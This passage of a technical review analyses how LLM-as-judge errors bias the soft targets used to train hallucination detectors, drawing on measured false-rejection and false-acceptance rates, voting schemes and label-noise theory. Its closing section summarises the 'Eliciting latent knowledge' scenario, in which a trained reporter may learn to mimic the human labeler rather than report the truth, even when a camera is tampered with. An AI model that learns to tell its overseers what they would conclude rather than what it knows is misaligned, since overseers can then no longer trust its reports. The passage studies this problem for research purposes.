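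On the remaining 1,853 answers, kappa works out to about 0.91. Valjakka and colleagues also used GPT-5 mini on TruthfulQA questions, but with the factual prompt they obtained a kappa of only 0.48 to 0.66. They used a different prompt and discarded no answers, but their answers also came from small chat models, and the length limit cut off 192 of the 297 mid-text. A judge's error rate on a dataset's own answers may therefore poorly predict how well the same judge does on answers a developer has sampled.

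### How errors vary with the answer and its author

All seven judges in the study by Valjakka and colleagues disagreed with the annotator more often on longer answers. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, and 20% to 23% of answers cut off by the limit. Long answers contain more claims to check, and people also find them harder to judge. Kappa between the two annotators was 0.83 on complete answers and 0.75 on cut-off ones.

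Error rates also differ between answering models. These are the shares of correct answers that the three best judges rejected with the factual prompt:

| Judge | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 9% | 27% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9% | 6% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 7% | 16% |

Mistral's longer answers may explain part of the gap. A developer who measures a judge on Gemma's answers and then uses it to label Mistral's would underestimate its false rejections by more than half.

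Wrong answers can be harder to catch when they come from a stronger model. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, without reference answers. The judges recognized a much smaller share of the stronger models' errors. Gupta and Joshi, summarizing this work, report that judges rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models and 17% from strong ones, so b rises from 32% to 83%.

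### Hard questions and clustered errors

Zhou and colleagues also sorted the problems by difficulty, measured by the average success rate of all 15 models over 64 attempts each. The judges accepted correct answers more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues connect the rejection of correct answers on hard problems with mistakes the judges make when they work through a problem themselves. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

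A judge that is given the reference does not need to solve the problem, so the effect could be much weaker for the judges that label training data. In the data of Valjakka and colleagues, the answering models did worst on HotpotQA, where 72% of the answers were hallucinated. GPT-5 mini, using the factual prompt, still agreed better with the annotator on HotpotQA than on TruthfulQA for all three answering models. But the factual criterion also requires the judge to check details that the reference does not mention. It can check those only against its own knowledge, as in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, and it may again make more errors on obscure subjects.

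Soft targets use several answers to the same question, so it matters whether the judge's errors on those answers are correlated. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) studied this with rule-based checkers for mathematics, using eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to each of 24,998 problems. The intraclass correlation of the checkers' errors was 0.53, where 0 means errors are spread over all answers regardless of the problem and 1 means the checker is wrong on either all eight answers to a problem or none. People labeled only 5,556 of the nearly 200,000 answers, so this figure rests mostly on errors identified automatically.

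With a correlation ρ, n verdicts carry as much information about the average error as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.53, both eight and ten verdicts are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Even unlimited answers to the same problem cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 1.9.

One cause of clustered errors is the form of the answer. If a checker cannot parse a certain notation and the model uses it every time, all eight verdicts are wrong. Xin found correlations of 0.47 for answers with fractions and 0.69 for those with square roots, but almost none for answers with units. The same thing happens in question answering when a model keeps writing "Lewis" and the judge accepts only "Sinclair Lewis".

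Xin cautions that shared difficulty could also make errors cluster. If the checker errs independently on each answer, but its error rate is 1% on some problems and 60% on others, the errors will cluster when pooled over all problems. For someone training a model on the verdicts, this may be a different problem from clustering caused by notation, but for soft targets the two are much the same. In both cases the judge is less reliable on some questions than on others, and more samples will not fix that.

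A more harmless explanation is that questions differ in how many wrong answers they draw, and the judge errs at different rates on right and wrong answers. Its errors would then cluster somewhat even if a and b were the same on every question. This alone is unlikely to explain a correlation of 0.53. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, its chance of error on a question is a(1 − p), which lies between 0 and a, so the correlation cannot exceed a. To reach 0.53, such a checker would have to reject more than half of all correct answers.

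### Wrong and incomplete references

Even a judge that compares texts perfectly will err if the reference is bad. An incomplete reference leads to false rejections, and a wrong entry among the accepted answers, such as "Grace Hegger", leads to false acceptances. If the only reference is wrong, the judge rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one that matches it.

Evidence on how often this happens comes mainly from other tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu and Kang in which 16.4% of a model's answers that had been marked wrong were in fact correct, because the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed. In a sample of questions that call for a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

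The 16.4% is a share of rejected answers, not the false rejection rate a. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge rejects 2% of its correct answers and all of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge rejects 100 wrong ones and 18 correct ones, so 15% of its rejections are mistaken even though a is only 2%. For better models, a larger share of the apparent errors comes from the judge or the reference.

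### The judge's own beliefs

A knowledgeable judge might overrule a wrong reference, but it might equally overrule a good one. Fujikawa and Sato's second check of rejected answers shows how often a judge's knowledge conflicts with the reference. They discarded an answer when GPT-5 mini first rejected it against the reference and then called it factual from its own knowledge. This affected about 3% of answers on TriviaQA and 18% to 25% on SQuAD, where the share in the training data rose with the size of the answering model. SQuAD's questions were written for specific passages, which Fujikawa and Sato did not show to the models, so many of the questions probably have more than one defensible answer. They did not have people settle these conflicts, and some of the discarded answers may only have sounded plausible to the judge.

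Discarding answers that receive conflicting verdicts can also distort soft targets. Suppose a judge marks five of ten answers to a question as wrong, then marks two of those five as factual on a second check. If those two are correct and all the other verdicts are right, the true share of wrong answers is 3 in 10, but discarding the two gives 3 in 8.

Judges also differ in how strictly they follow an instruction to rely on the reference. Under Valjakka and colleagues' support prompt, which forbids outside knowledge, GPT-5.4 rejected 76% of correct answers and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 17%. Claude may have used outside knowledge to confirm the added details, or it may have judged only the part that answers the question. Valjakka and colleagues do not identify the cause. The less literal judge came closer to the human labels here, but using outside knowledge would do harm where the judge is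 wrong and the reference is right.

These two were the newest judges in the study. Valjakka and colleagues used the later GPT-5.6 Sol only to shorten answers, so the error rates they report do not include it.

A judge may also favor answers it wrote itself, a tendency called self-preference. Two of the judges were also answering models, which allows a limited comparison. With the factual prompt, Gemma-2-9B accepted 33% of its own wrong answers, 28% of Llama's and 40% of Mistral's. Llama-3-8B accepted 63% of its own, 51% of Gemma's and 76% of Mistral's. Both were more lenient with Mistral than with themselves, so there is no clear sign of self-preference. It remains possible, because the models' wrong answers may differ in how easy they are to spot. Valjakka and colleagues base none of their main conclusions on the self-judged answers.

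### Refusals and expressions of doubt

Some apparent errors come from disagreement about how to label a response when the model does not answer. Valjakka and colleagues do not count "I am not sure" as a hallucination, because it asserts nothing false. *CHORD* likewise labels an explicit "I don't know" as truthful. Li and colleagues' judge puts such responses in a third class, which they exclude when testing detectors. A containment rule like the one Snyder and colleagues used marks these responses as incorrect because they do not contain the reference answer.

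For a single question the choice can matter more than any of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model gives three right answers, three wrong ones and four refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Soft target |
|---|---|
| Count as correct | 0.3 |
| Leave out | 0.5 |
| Count as incorrect | 0.7 |

The proof that soft targets are unbiased assumes that every answer is either correct or incorrect, so the developer has to decide how to label refusals before measuring any error rate. A refusal should not count as incorrect if the detector is used to warn users about false statements, but it probably should if the detector is used to decide when to pass a question to a stronger model, because the user still has no answer.

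## How judge errors shift the target

In the Sinclair Lewis example, the judge's two false rejections added 0.2 to the target and its one false acceptance subtracted 0.1, so the target was 0.5 instead of 0.4. The same calculation works for any question and any judge, and it shows when the two kinds of mistake cancel.

### The expected target for one question

A sampled answer is correct with probability 1 − p, and the judge then rejects it with probability a. It is incorrect with probability p, and the judge then rejects it with probability 1 − b. Adding the two ways of getting a verdict of 1 gives the expected target

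t = a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = a + Jp, where J = 1 − a − b.

With a perfect judge, a and b are 0, J is 1 and t equals p. With any other judge, t changes linearly with p, from a for a question the model always answers correctly to 1 − b for one it always gets wrong. The slope J is the judge's discrimination. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) calls it Youden's index and uses it as a measure of judge quality. If J is 0, the judge rejects right and wrong answers equally often, so the expected target does not depend on p.

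Subtracting p gives the bias:

t − p = a(1 − p) − bp.

The bias in the target is the probability that the model gives a correct answer and the judge rejects it, minus the probability that the model gives an incorrect answer and the judge accepts it. Suppose the model answers incorrectly with probability p, and the judge rejects correct answers at rate a and accepts incorrect ones at rate b. For an imperfect judge, the bias is then zero only when p = a/(a + b). When p is lower, correct answers are common enough that wrong rejections outnumber wrong acceptances on average, so the target is too high, and when p is higher the target is too low.

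*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation for a model's accuracy. In its example, the judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones, so the estimated accuracy matches the true accuracy only when the true accuracy is 75%, or p = 0.25. If a judge makes both mistakes at the same rate, the two match only at p = 0.5.

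Because wrong rejections and wrong acceptances offset each other, a better judge can produce a more biased target. Suppose p is 0.20 and a judge has a = 0.10 and b = 0.40. It wrongly rejects 8% of all answers and wrongly accepts 8%, so the target is unbiased for this question. Lowering b to 0.05 cuts wrong acceptances to 1% but leaves wrong rejections at 8%, so the bias rises from 0 to 0.07. The improved judge is still preferable in general, since J has risen from 0.50 to 0.85 and the old judge was unbiased only at p = 0.20.

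### What more samples can do

With the improved judge, the expected target for this question is 0.27. The mean squared error of the soft target ŷ, measured from p, has two parts:

E[(ŷ − p)²] = (t − p)² + t(1 − t)/N.

Only the second part depends on the number of samples N. The table gives square roots so the figures are on the same scale as the target.

| Samples | Bias | Sampling error | Typical miss | Typical miss with a perfect judge |
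|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Beyond about 40 samples, the judge contributes more to the error than sampling does. With 1,000 samples, a conventional 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.24 to 0.30 and exclude the true rate of 0.20. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which covers testing AI products, likewise points out that adding test tasks makes a biased conclusion more precise without making it less biased.

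In training, the bias matters even when N is well below 40, because a probe learns from many questions at once. Across 1,000 questions with p = 0.20 and ten answers each, the sampling error of the average target is only 0.004, while the bias is still 0.07.

The average verdict is still the lowest-variance unbiased estimate of t, but not of p. No formula can recover p from the verdicts alone, because a question with p = 0.20 and this judge produces verdicts with exactly the same probabilities as a question with p = 0.27 and a perfect judge. The developer needs information about a and b from another source, and can then invert the formula for t to recover p.

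### Measured error rates in the formula

Valjakka and colleagues counted 166 correct and 134 incorrect answers from Llama-3-8B. With the support prompt, GPT-5 mini rejected 70 of the correct answers and accepted 3 of the incorrect ones, so a is 0.42 and b is 0.02. With the factual prompt, it rejected 15 and accepted 21, so a is 0.09 and b is 0.16. These rates are averages over many questions, applied here to single questions for illustration.

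| True error rate | Expected target, support prompt | Expected target, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

A question that the model answers wrongly one time in five should have a target of 0.20, but its target averages 0.53 with the support prompt and 0.24 with the factual prompt. With the support prompt, the average target equals the true error rate p only at p = 0.95, so nearly every target is too high. With the factual prompt, the two are equal at p = 0.37, so targets are slightly too high for easy questions and too low for hard ones.

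The shifts appeared again when Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rejudge the same answers to compare criteria and layouts. With the support prompt, it rejected 72 correct answers and accepted 1 incorrect one. With the factual prompt, it rejected 13 correct answers and accepted 15 incorrect ones. At p = 0.20, the expected targets become 0.55 with the support prompt and 0.24 with the factual prompt.

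Average rates can still be badly wrong for a particular question. The formula is exact when a and b are the question's own rates, which depend on how the model phrases its answers. In the Sinclair Lewis example, a was one third because a third of the correct answers left out his first name. On a question about a year, the same containment rule might never reject a correct answer.

The rates also vary with subject and answering model. Fiedler measured J for two judges on two subjects from MMLU-Pro:

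| Judge | Subject | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | maths | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | maths | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The estimate of J, 0.09, is uncertain enough that the true value could be zero. If J is 0.09, questions the model always gets right and questions it always gets wrong would have expected targets only 0.09 apart.

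The same average target can also result from very different biases on individual questions. Suppose p is 0.20 on every question and the judge never accepts a wrong answer, but rejects 10% of correct ones. If those rejections are spread evenly across questions, every question has an expected target of 0.28. If the judge instead rejects every correct answer on a tenth of the questions and none elsewhere, nine tenths of the targets are unbiased and the rest are always 1. The average target is 0.28 in both cases.

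### Random and systematic errors

A judge with a 10% false rejection rate on one question might reject each correct answer with 10% probability, independently each time it judges. Or it might always reject one particular phrasing, such as a bare surname, that the model uses in a tenth of its correct answers. The formula gives the same t for both judges, and telling them apart requires judging each answer more than once.

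The effect of repeated judging depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. Averaging them reduces the variance but leaves the expected target at t, even if the errors are random, because every verdict on a correct answer still has a 10% chance of being wrong. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) calls judge bias irreducible in this sense, because it does not shrink with more judge calls or more sampled answers.

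A majority vote can reduce the bias, because it replaces the verdicts on each answer with the more common one before any averaging over answers. Take a = 0.10, b = 0.05 and p = 0.20 again:

| Verdicts per answer, majority vote | Expected target, purely random errors | Expected target, purely systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Voting works only on answers that the judge gets right more than half the time. If it rejects a certain correct answer in 60% of runs, a majority vote over three runs rejects it 65% of the time, and adding more runs pushes that rate towards 100%.

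Language model judges make some random errors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models each choose the better response in 29 pairs, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. Setting the temperature to 0 helps but does not guarantee identical verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times at temperature 0 on a cloud service and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. Both studies concern preferences between responses, and Yagubyan paired responses of similar quality. Comparing a short answer with a reference is usually more clear-cut, so verdicts on correctness may flip less often.

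Yagubyan found that the majority verdict of 11 runs matched that of all 50 with 95% probability on average. But the majority verdict of 50 runs is only the judge's most frequent one, and it may be wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a study of judges for software engineering, likewise cautions that a judge can consistently repeat a systematic error.

How many of a judge's errors repetition can remove therefore depends on how strongly its errors on the same item are correlated across runs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates this correlation for panels of copies of one model, tested on LLMBar, a set of paired responses to instructions. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. By the formula applied earlier to Xin's maths checkers, even unlimited votes from a Qwen3 judge carry about as much information as 1.1 independent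 votes, and unlimited votes from a MiniMax judge about as much as 1.5. Errors also remained correlated when panels mixed models from different families but gave them the same prompt.

Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority makes a judge pass fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested a rule that passes a proof only if the same judge passes it in all three runs. The rule raised the agreement score of GPT-OSS, which tended to pass too many proofs, from 0.851 to 0.888. DeepSeek, whose errors were already balanced, did no better than in its best single run. The rule would harm a judge that mostly rejects too much. With purely random errors at a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, it raises a to 0.27 and reduces b almost to 0, so the expected target at p = 0.20 rises from 0.27 to 0.42.

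Judging an answer again does not help when the judge is a string rule or another fixed procedure. The combined rule that Miftakhova and Zaytsev used has no random step, so it would return the same verdict each time.

### When the reference answer is wrong

A wrong reference answer is the extreme case of a systematic error. Suppose the model gives the true answer 70% of the time, the wrong answer stored as the reference 10% of the time, and other wrong answers 20% of the time. The true error rate is 0.3, but a judge that strictly follows the reference accepts only the stored answer, so the expected target is 0.9.

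In the formula, a is 1 because the judge rejects every correct answer, and b is 1/3 because it accepts one third of the incorrect ones. J is therefore −1/3, and when J is negative, the target moves in the opposite direction from p. If the model improves until it gives the true answer 90% of the time and the stored one 5%, p falls to 0.1 while the target rises to 0.95.

The error in the target depends on how often the model gives the reference answer. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) describes a question about where Andy Murray started playing tennis whose reference answer is "2005". No sensible answer matches a year, so the target will be close to 1 even when the model answers correctly. Another question asks who is president of Peru now, and its reference answer is Ollanta Humala, whose term ended in 2016. A model that relies on old text may give this outdated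 answer and get a low target. TriviaQA also contains questions whose answers change, such as one cited in *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) about the last British man to reach a Grand Slam singles final in tennis.

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, a 2026 study of how well models estimate their own accuracy, manually checked 100 TriviaQA questions and found three wrong reference answers and five incomplete ones. The model's answers to the three questions with wrong references had all counted as incorrect. None of the wrong references were among the 50 questions drawn from a set that at least one version of the model had answered correctly. The sample is small, but bad references are likely to be concentrated among the questions with the highest targets, where they make questions look like ones the model cannot answer.

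A language model used as a judge may notice that a reference is wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones and having 13 models grade answers against them. Some replacements were plausible, and others were random answers of the same type, such as 126 for the number of University of California campuses, which is 10. They count a verdict as accurate if it follows the reference, so some of their successes are errors here. On questions from Natural Questions, the results for two judges were:

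| Judge | Wrong reference | Rejected the true answer | Accepted the answer matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | plausible | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | random | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o | plausible | 96.6% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | random | 91.7% | 26.8% |

GPT-4o often refused to accept an answer that it believed false, even when the reference supported it. But it still rejected nearly all the true answers because they did not match the reference. In the example with p = 0.3, if both judges reject all other wrong answers, the rates for plausible references give an expected target of 0.879 with GPT-5 and 0.905 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's target is slightly more biased, even though it makes fewer mistakes on this question, because it has fewer false acceptances to offset its false rejections.

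Majority voting did not resolve the conflict. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that random wrong references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, as they define it, by 40.3 points when it reasoned step by step and by 42.7 points when they took a majority vote over several such attempts. Plausible references lowered it by 8.1 and 7.1 points, respectively.

### Three meanings of "unbiased"

Because errors on different questions can cancel, targets can be unbiased in three senses.

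- **For each question:** t equals p on every single question. Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove this for a perfect judge.
- **Given what the detector sees:** among questions that look the same to the detector, the average of t equals the average of p. Errors on individual questions may remain if they cancel within each such group.
- **Over the dataset:** the average of t over all questions equals the average of p.

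Each property implies the ones below it, but not the reverse, as an example with two questions shows. Suppose the judge has a = b = 0.10 on both questions.

| Question | True error rate | Expected target | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.20 | 0.26 | +0.06 |
| Hard | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The targets are unbiased on average over this small dataset but biased for each question. Whether they are unbiased given the detector's input depends on whether the hidden states separate the two questions. If they don't, the detector's best output is 0.50 for both questions, which is their true average. If they do, training moves its outputs towards 0.26 and 0.74, which are both wrong.

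Training needs the middle property, because the detector learns the average target of questions it cannot tell apart. If a judge has the same nonzero error rates everywhere, the bias of each group is a − (a + b)r, where r is the group's average error rate. This bias is zero only if r = a/(a + b). The judge therefore satisfies the property only if every group has the same average error rate, and then the detector has nothing to learn.

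Error rates that vary between questions can in principle balance within each group. For example, some references might be incomplete and others might include a wrong alias, such as "Grace Hegger", with nothing in the hidden states to distinguish them. But many judge errors depend on the subject, the question's difficulty or the answer's length, and hidden states probably carry information about all three.

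Comparing the overall share of 1s with the error rate in a human-marked sample tests only the average over the dataset. GPT-5 mini would pass that test easily. In the repeat run with the structured factual prompt, it rejected 56 correct answers and accepted 60 incorrect ones. These 116 errors nearly cancelled out, so it marked 44.1% of the 900 answers as wrong, less than half a percentage point below the annotator's 44.6%. Separating the answers by model exposes some of the cancellation, since the judged share was 3.0 points too low for Gemma-2-9B and 2.3 points too high for Mistral-7B.

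## What a detector learns from shifted targets

In the example with one easy and one hard question, training moved the detector's outputs towards 0.26 and 0.74, although the true error rates were 0.20 and 0.80. Both outputs were wrong, but the easy question still had the lower score. A developer who only needs a ranking might accept these errors. Whether the ranking holds depends on how the judge's error rates vary from question to question.

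### The output that minimizes cross-entropy

With a perfect judge, cross-entropy training moves the detector towards the average true error rate of the questions it cannot tell apart. With a faulty judge, the same reasoning applies to the expected targets, so the best output for a group of questions that look the same to the detector is

q = the average of a + Jp over the group,

where every question has its own a, J and p. A detector approaches this output if it is flexible enough to give each distinguishable group its own value and has enough training data. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, list logistic loss, another name for cross-entropy, among the losses from which one can recover a label's probability. Here the label is the judge's verdict, so the detector recovers the probability of a verdict of 1.

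With limited data, a very flexible detector may memorize its training questions. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) defines a network as memorizing an input when it outputs each label as often as that label was observed for the input. If an input appears three times with the labels 1, 1 and 0, the network outputs 1 two thirds of the time. A hallucination detector that did this would reproduce each question's soft target, including its sampling noise and judge errors. Liu also trained a network on small photographs, some with deliberately wrong labels, and it eventually fit the right and wrong labels alike. Longer training is therefore not a reliable way to filter out a judge's mistakes.

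### When the error rates are the same on every question

If a and b are constant and J is positive, the expected targets for two questions with true error rates p and p′ differ by J(p − p′). Because J is positive, the expected targets rank questions in the same order as their true error rates. A detector that ranks questions by their expected targets therefore has the best AUROC that its inputs allow.

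Menon, van Rooyen, Ong and Williamson proved a general version of this in 2015. Charoenphakdee and colleagues summarize the result as saying that AUROC can be maximized using corrupted labels without knowing the noise rates. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) and *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) restate it.

The measured AUROC does change if the test labels come from the same judge. Let u be the share of answers judged incorrect that really are incorrect, and v the share of answers judged correct that are really incorrect. A formula that Charoenphakdee and colleagues derive implies that

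measured AUROC − 0.5 = (u − v) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

With a = 0.10, b = 0.05 and an overall error rate of 30%, u is 0.80 and v is 0.02, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score about 0.73. Every detector's advantage over chance shrinks by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. This holds only if the judge's errors are unrelated to the detector's score, both among right answers and among wrong ones.

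A detector trained on shifted targets does not learn the true probabilities of error. With the same judge, it learns 0.525 where the true error rate is 0.5. The gap is larger at lower risks, where many systems set their thresholds. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show that p exceeds a cut-off c exactly when the expected target exceeds a + Jc. A system that should abstain above a true risk of 0.20 therefore needs a cut-off of 0.27. If the developer leaves it at 0.20, the system abstains whenever the true risk exceeds 0.12. GPT-5 mini, judging Llama-3-8B's answers under the support prompt, had a = 0.42 and b = 0.02. With those rates, every expected target is at least 0.42, so a system with a cut-off of 0.20 would abstain on every question.

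Training also needs more data, because the targets lie closer together. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a group of questions with p = 0.20 from one with p = 0.40. To be equally sure of the difference, the developer needs about 1.5 times as many sampled answers with a = 0.10 and b = 0.05 as with a perfect judge, and nearly four times as many with a = 0.42 and b = 0.02. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) derives a bound on how far a trained ranking falls short of the best one. The bound contains the factor 2/(u − v), so halving u − v doubles it. Sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so offsetting that doubling takes about four times as much data.

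A linear probe may lose some of the ranking even when the rates are constant. Its output follows a fixed S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, while the expected targets run only from a to 1 − b. Training may reorder the questions as it adjusts the weights to fit these targets better. Charoenphakdee and colleagues find a related problem in training on pairs of examples. With corrupted labels, most common losses gain extra terms that depend on the detector, so the detector with the lowest loss may differ from the one that clean labels would select. The extra terms become constant for a symmetric loss, whose values for a score and its negative always add up to the same number. In their experiments, symmetric losses did significantly better than many well-known alternatives. But the developer cannot recover probabilities from a detector trained this way, so the method suits only systems that need just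 a ranking or a yes-or-no decision.

Menon and colleagues suggest the Isotron, an existing algorithm that keeps the linear score but replaces the fixed curve with any rising curve that fits the labels. They tested it on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels more often for digits that were hard to tell apart. With 45% of the training labels flipped, the Isotron classified 81% of the test images correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary linear method. With few flipped labels, the two did about equally well.

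### When the rates vary

Suppose the model answers one question briefly and another with added details, and the judge tends to reject details that the reference does not mention. The first row uses invented rates, and the second uses GPT-5 mini's rates under the support prompt.

| Question | True error rate | a | b | Expected target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answers | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
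| Elaborate answers | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

The second question is safer, but its target is much higher. A detector that can distinguish the two will wrongly rank the second as riskier, and more samples or training questions will make it do so more consistently. With these rates, a question with brief answers would need a true error rate above 0.54 to rank as riskier than the second question.

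Menon and colleagues split such a gap into parts. Using subscripts for the two questions,

t₂ − t₁ = J₁(p₂ − p₁) + (a₂ − a₁)(1 − p₂) + (b₁ − b₂)p₂.

The real difference in risk contributes −0.09, the difference in false rejection rates +0.296, and the difference in false acceptance rates +0.006, for a total of +0.21. False rejections matter most because the model usually answers the second question correctly, which gives the judge many correct answers to reject.

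A cut-off of one half can still separate questions correctly when the expected targets rank them wrongly. If a = b on each question, with both below 0.5, then t − 0.5 = (1 − 2a)(p − 0.5), so the expected target is on the same side of one half as the true error rate. Menon and colleagues prove that this holds however much the shared rate varies between questions. They also give an example in which the ranking is wrong. If a and b both equal p/2, the expected target is p(1.5 − p), which falls once p passes 0.75. A question with p = 0.75 then gets a target of 0.56, while a riskier one with p = 0.95 gets 0.52, though both targets are still above one half. Few developers can rely on this result, since most of the judges that Valjakka and colleagues measured had clearly unequal rates, and equal averages would not guarantee equal rates on each question.

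### Conditions that protect the order

Menon and colleagues prove that the order survives varying error rates under four conditions, given here in terms of a, b and p:

- On every question, a + b is less than 1.
- Both rates depend only on a score that ranks the questions in the same order as p.
- Neither rate falls as p rises towards 0.5, and neither rises beyond that point.
- The difference b − a never increases as p rises.

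Constant rates meet all four if a + b is less than 1. A human annotator who makes the most mistakes on borderline cases and is equally likely to err in either direction might also meet them.

Judge errors that grow with answer length generally fail the second condition. They would meet it only if length closely tracked the model's true error rate, but some questions call for a long answer that the model nearly always gets right, and others for a single name that it often gets wrong.

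Errors that grow with difficulty are less clear-cut. For the judges that Zhou and colleagues tested without references, a rose steeply with difficulty while b showed no clear trend. If a keeps rising beyond p = 0.5, this breaks the third condition. But the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and the order can survive without them. When a and b are smooth functions of p alone, the slope of the expected target is

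J + a′(1 − p) − b′p,

where a′ and b′ are the rates at which a and b change with p. A rising a makes the slope steeper. The judge then exaggerates the difference between easy and hard questions without reversing it.

The order may change when b rises quickly or a falls quickly as p increases. A fall in a could happen if a model adds more details on subjects it knows well and the judge rejects unsupported details. Menon and colleagues give an extreme example that breaks only the fourth condition. Their judge never accepts a wrong answer, and it rejects correct answers at a fixed rate, but only on questions where p is at most 0.5. If that rate is 0.4, the expected target is 0.67 for a question with p = 0.45 and 0.60 for one with p = 0.60.

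This is also hard to apply to the results of Zhou and colleagues because they measured difficulty by the average success of 15 models, which may differ from the success of the one model that a detector monitors. Suppose this model knows an obscure subject unusually well and answers a question wrongly only 10% of the time, but the question is hard for the judge, which has a = 0.49 and b = 0.20. The expected target is 0.52. An easy question that the model gets wrong 30% of the time, with a = 0.006 and b = 0.20, has an expected target of only 0.24. So difficulty preserves the order only if questions are as hard for the judge as they are for the model. Judges with a reference may be less affected.

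### When the inputs reveal the judge's errors

A detector can learn a judge's habits only if its inputs carry information about what triggers the errors. Suppose half the questions get brief answers and half get elaborate ones, with the rates from the earlier table, and the style of the answer is unrelated to the true error rate. The expected outputs are:

| What the hidden states reveal | p = 0.20 | p = 0.30 |
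|---|---|---|
| Error rate and style, brief answers | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Error rate and style, elaborate answers | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Error rate only | 0.38 | 0.45 |

If a detector's inputs reveal the answer style, it ranks every question with elaborate answers above every question with brief ones. Without that information, it learns from the average rates, a = 0.235 and b = 0.035, and ranks the questions correctly even though its probabilities are wrong. More informative inputs can therefore make the ranking worse while improving the training loss.

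A probe run after generation can use the finished answer, so its inputs probably reflect length, added details and hedging. A probe run before generation can still pick up the model's tendencies, including how long its answer is likely to be. Other errors are harder to learn. The stray alias "Grace Hegger" affects a single TriviaQA question, and the hidden states probably don't indicate which other questions have a bad alias. Unless the detector memorizes the question, it averages such an error over similar questions.

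Hiding the trigger from the detector does not always improve it. If elaborate answers really were correct more often, a detector without access to style would avoid learning the judge's bias but would also lose useful evidence.

### Learning the labeler instead of the truth

The same problem appears in AI safety research on systems that people cannot fully check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. They add a "reporter", a component trained on human labels to answer questions about the room. Training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the system's internal information implies, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief tampers with the camera, the two give different answers.

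Both reporters fit the training data equally well if every human label is right, but the human simulator fits better if any label is wrong, because it copies the mistake. A simpler version of this problem arises in hallucination detection, where a detector can learn to predict either p or the judge's average verdict. If the judge's errors are predictable from the detector's inputs, predicting the average verdict gives the lower loss.

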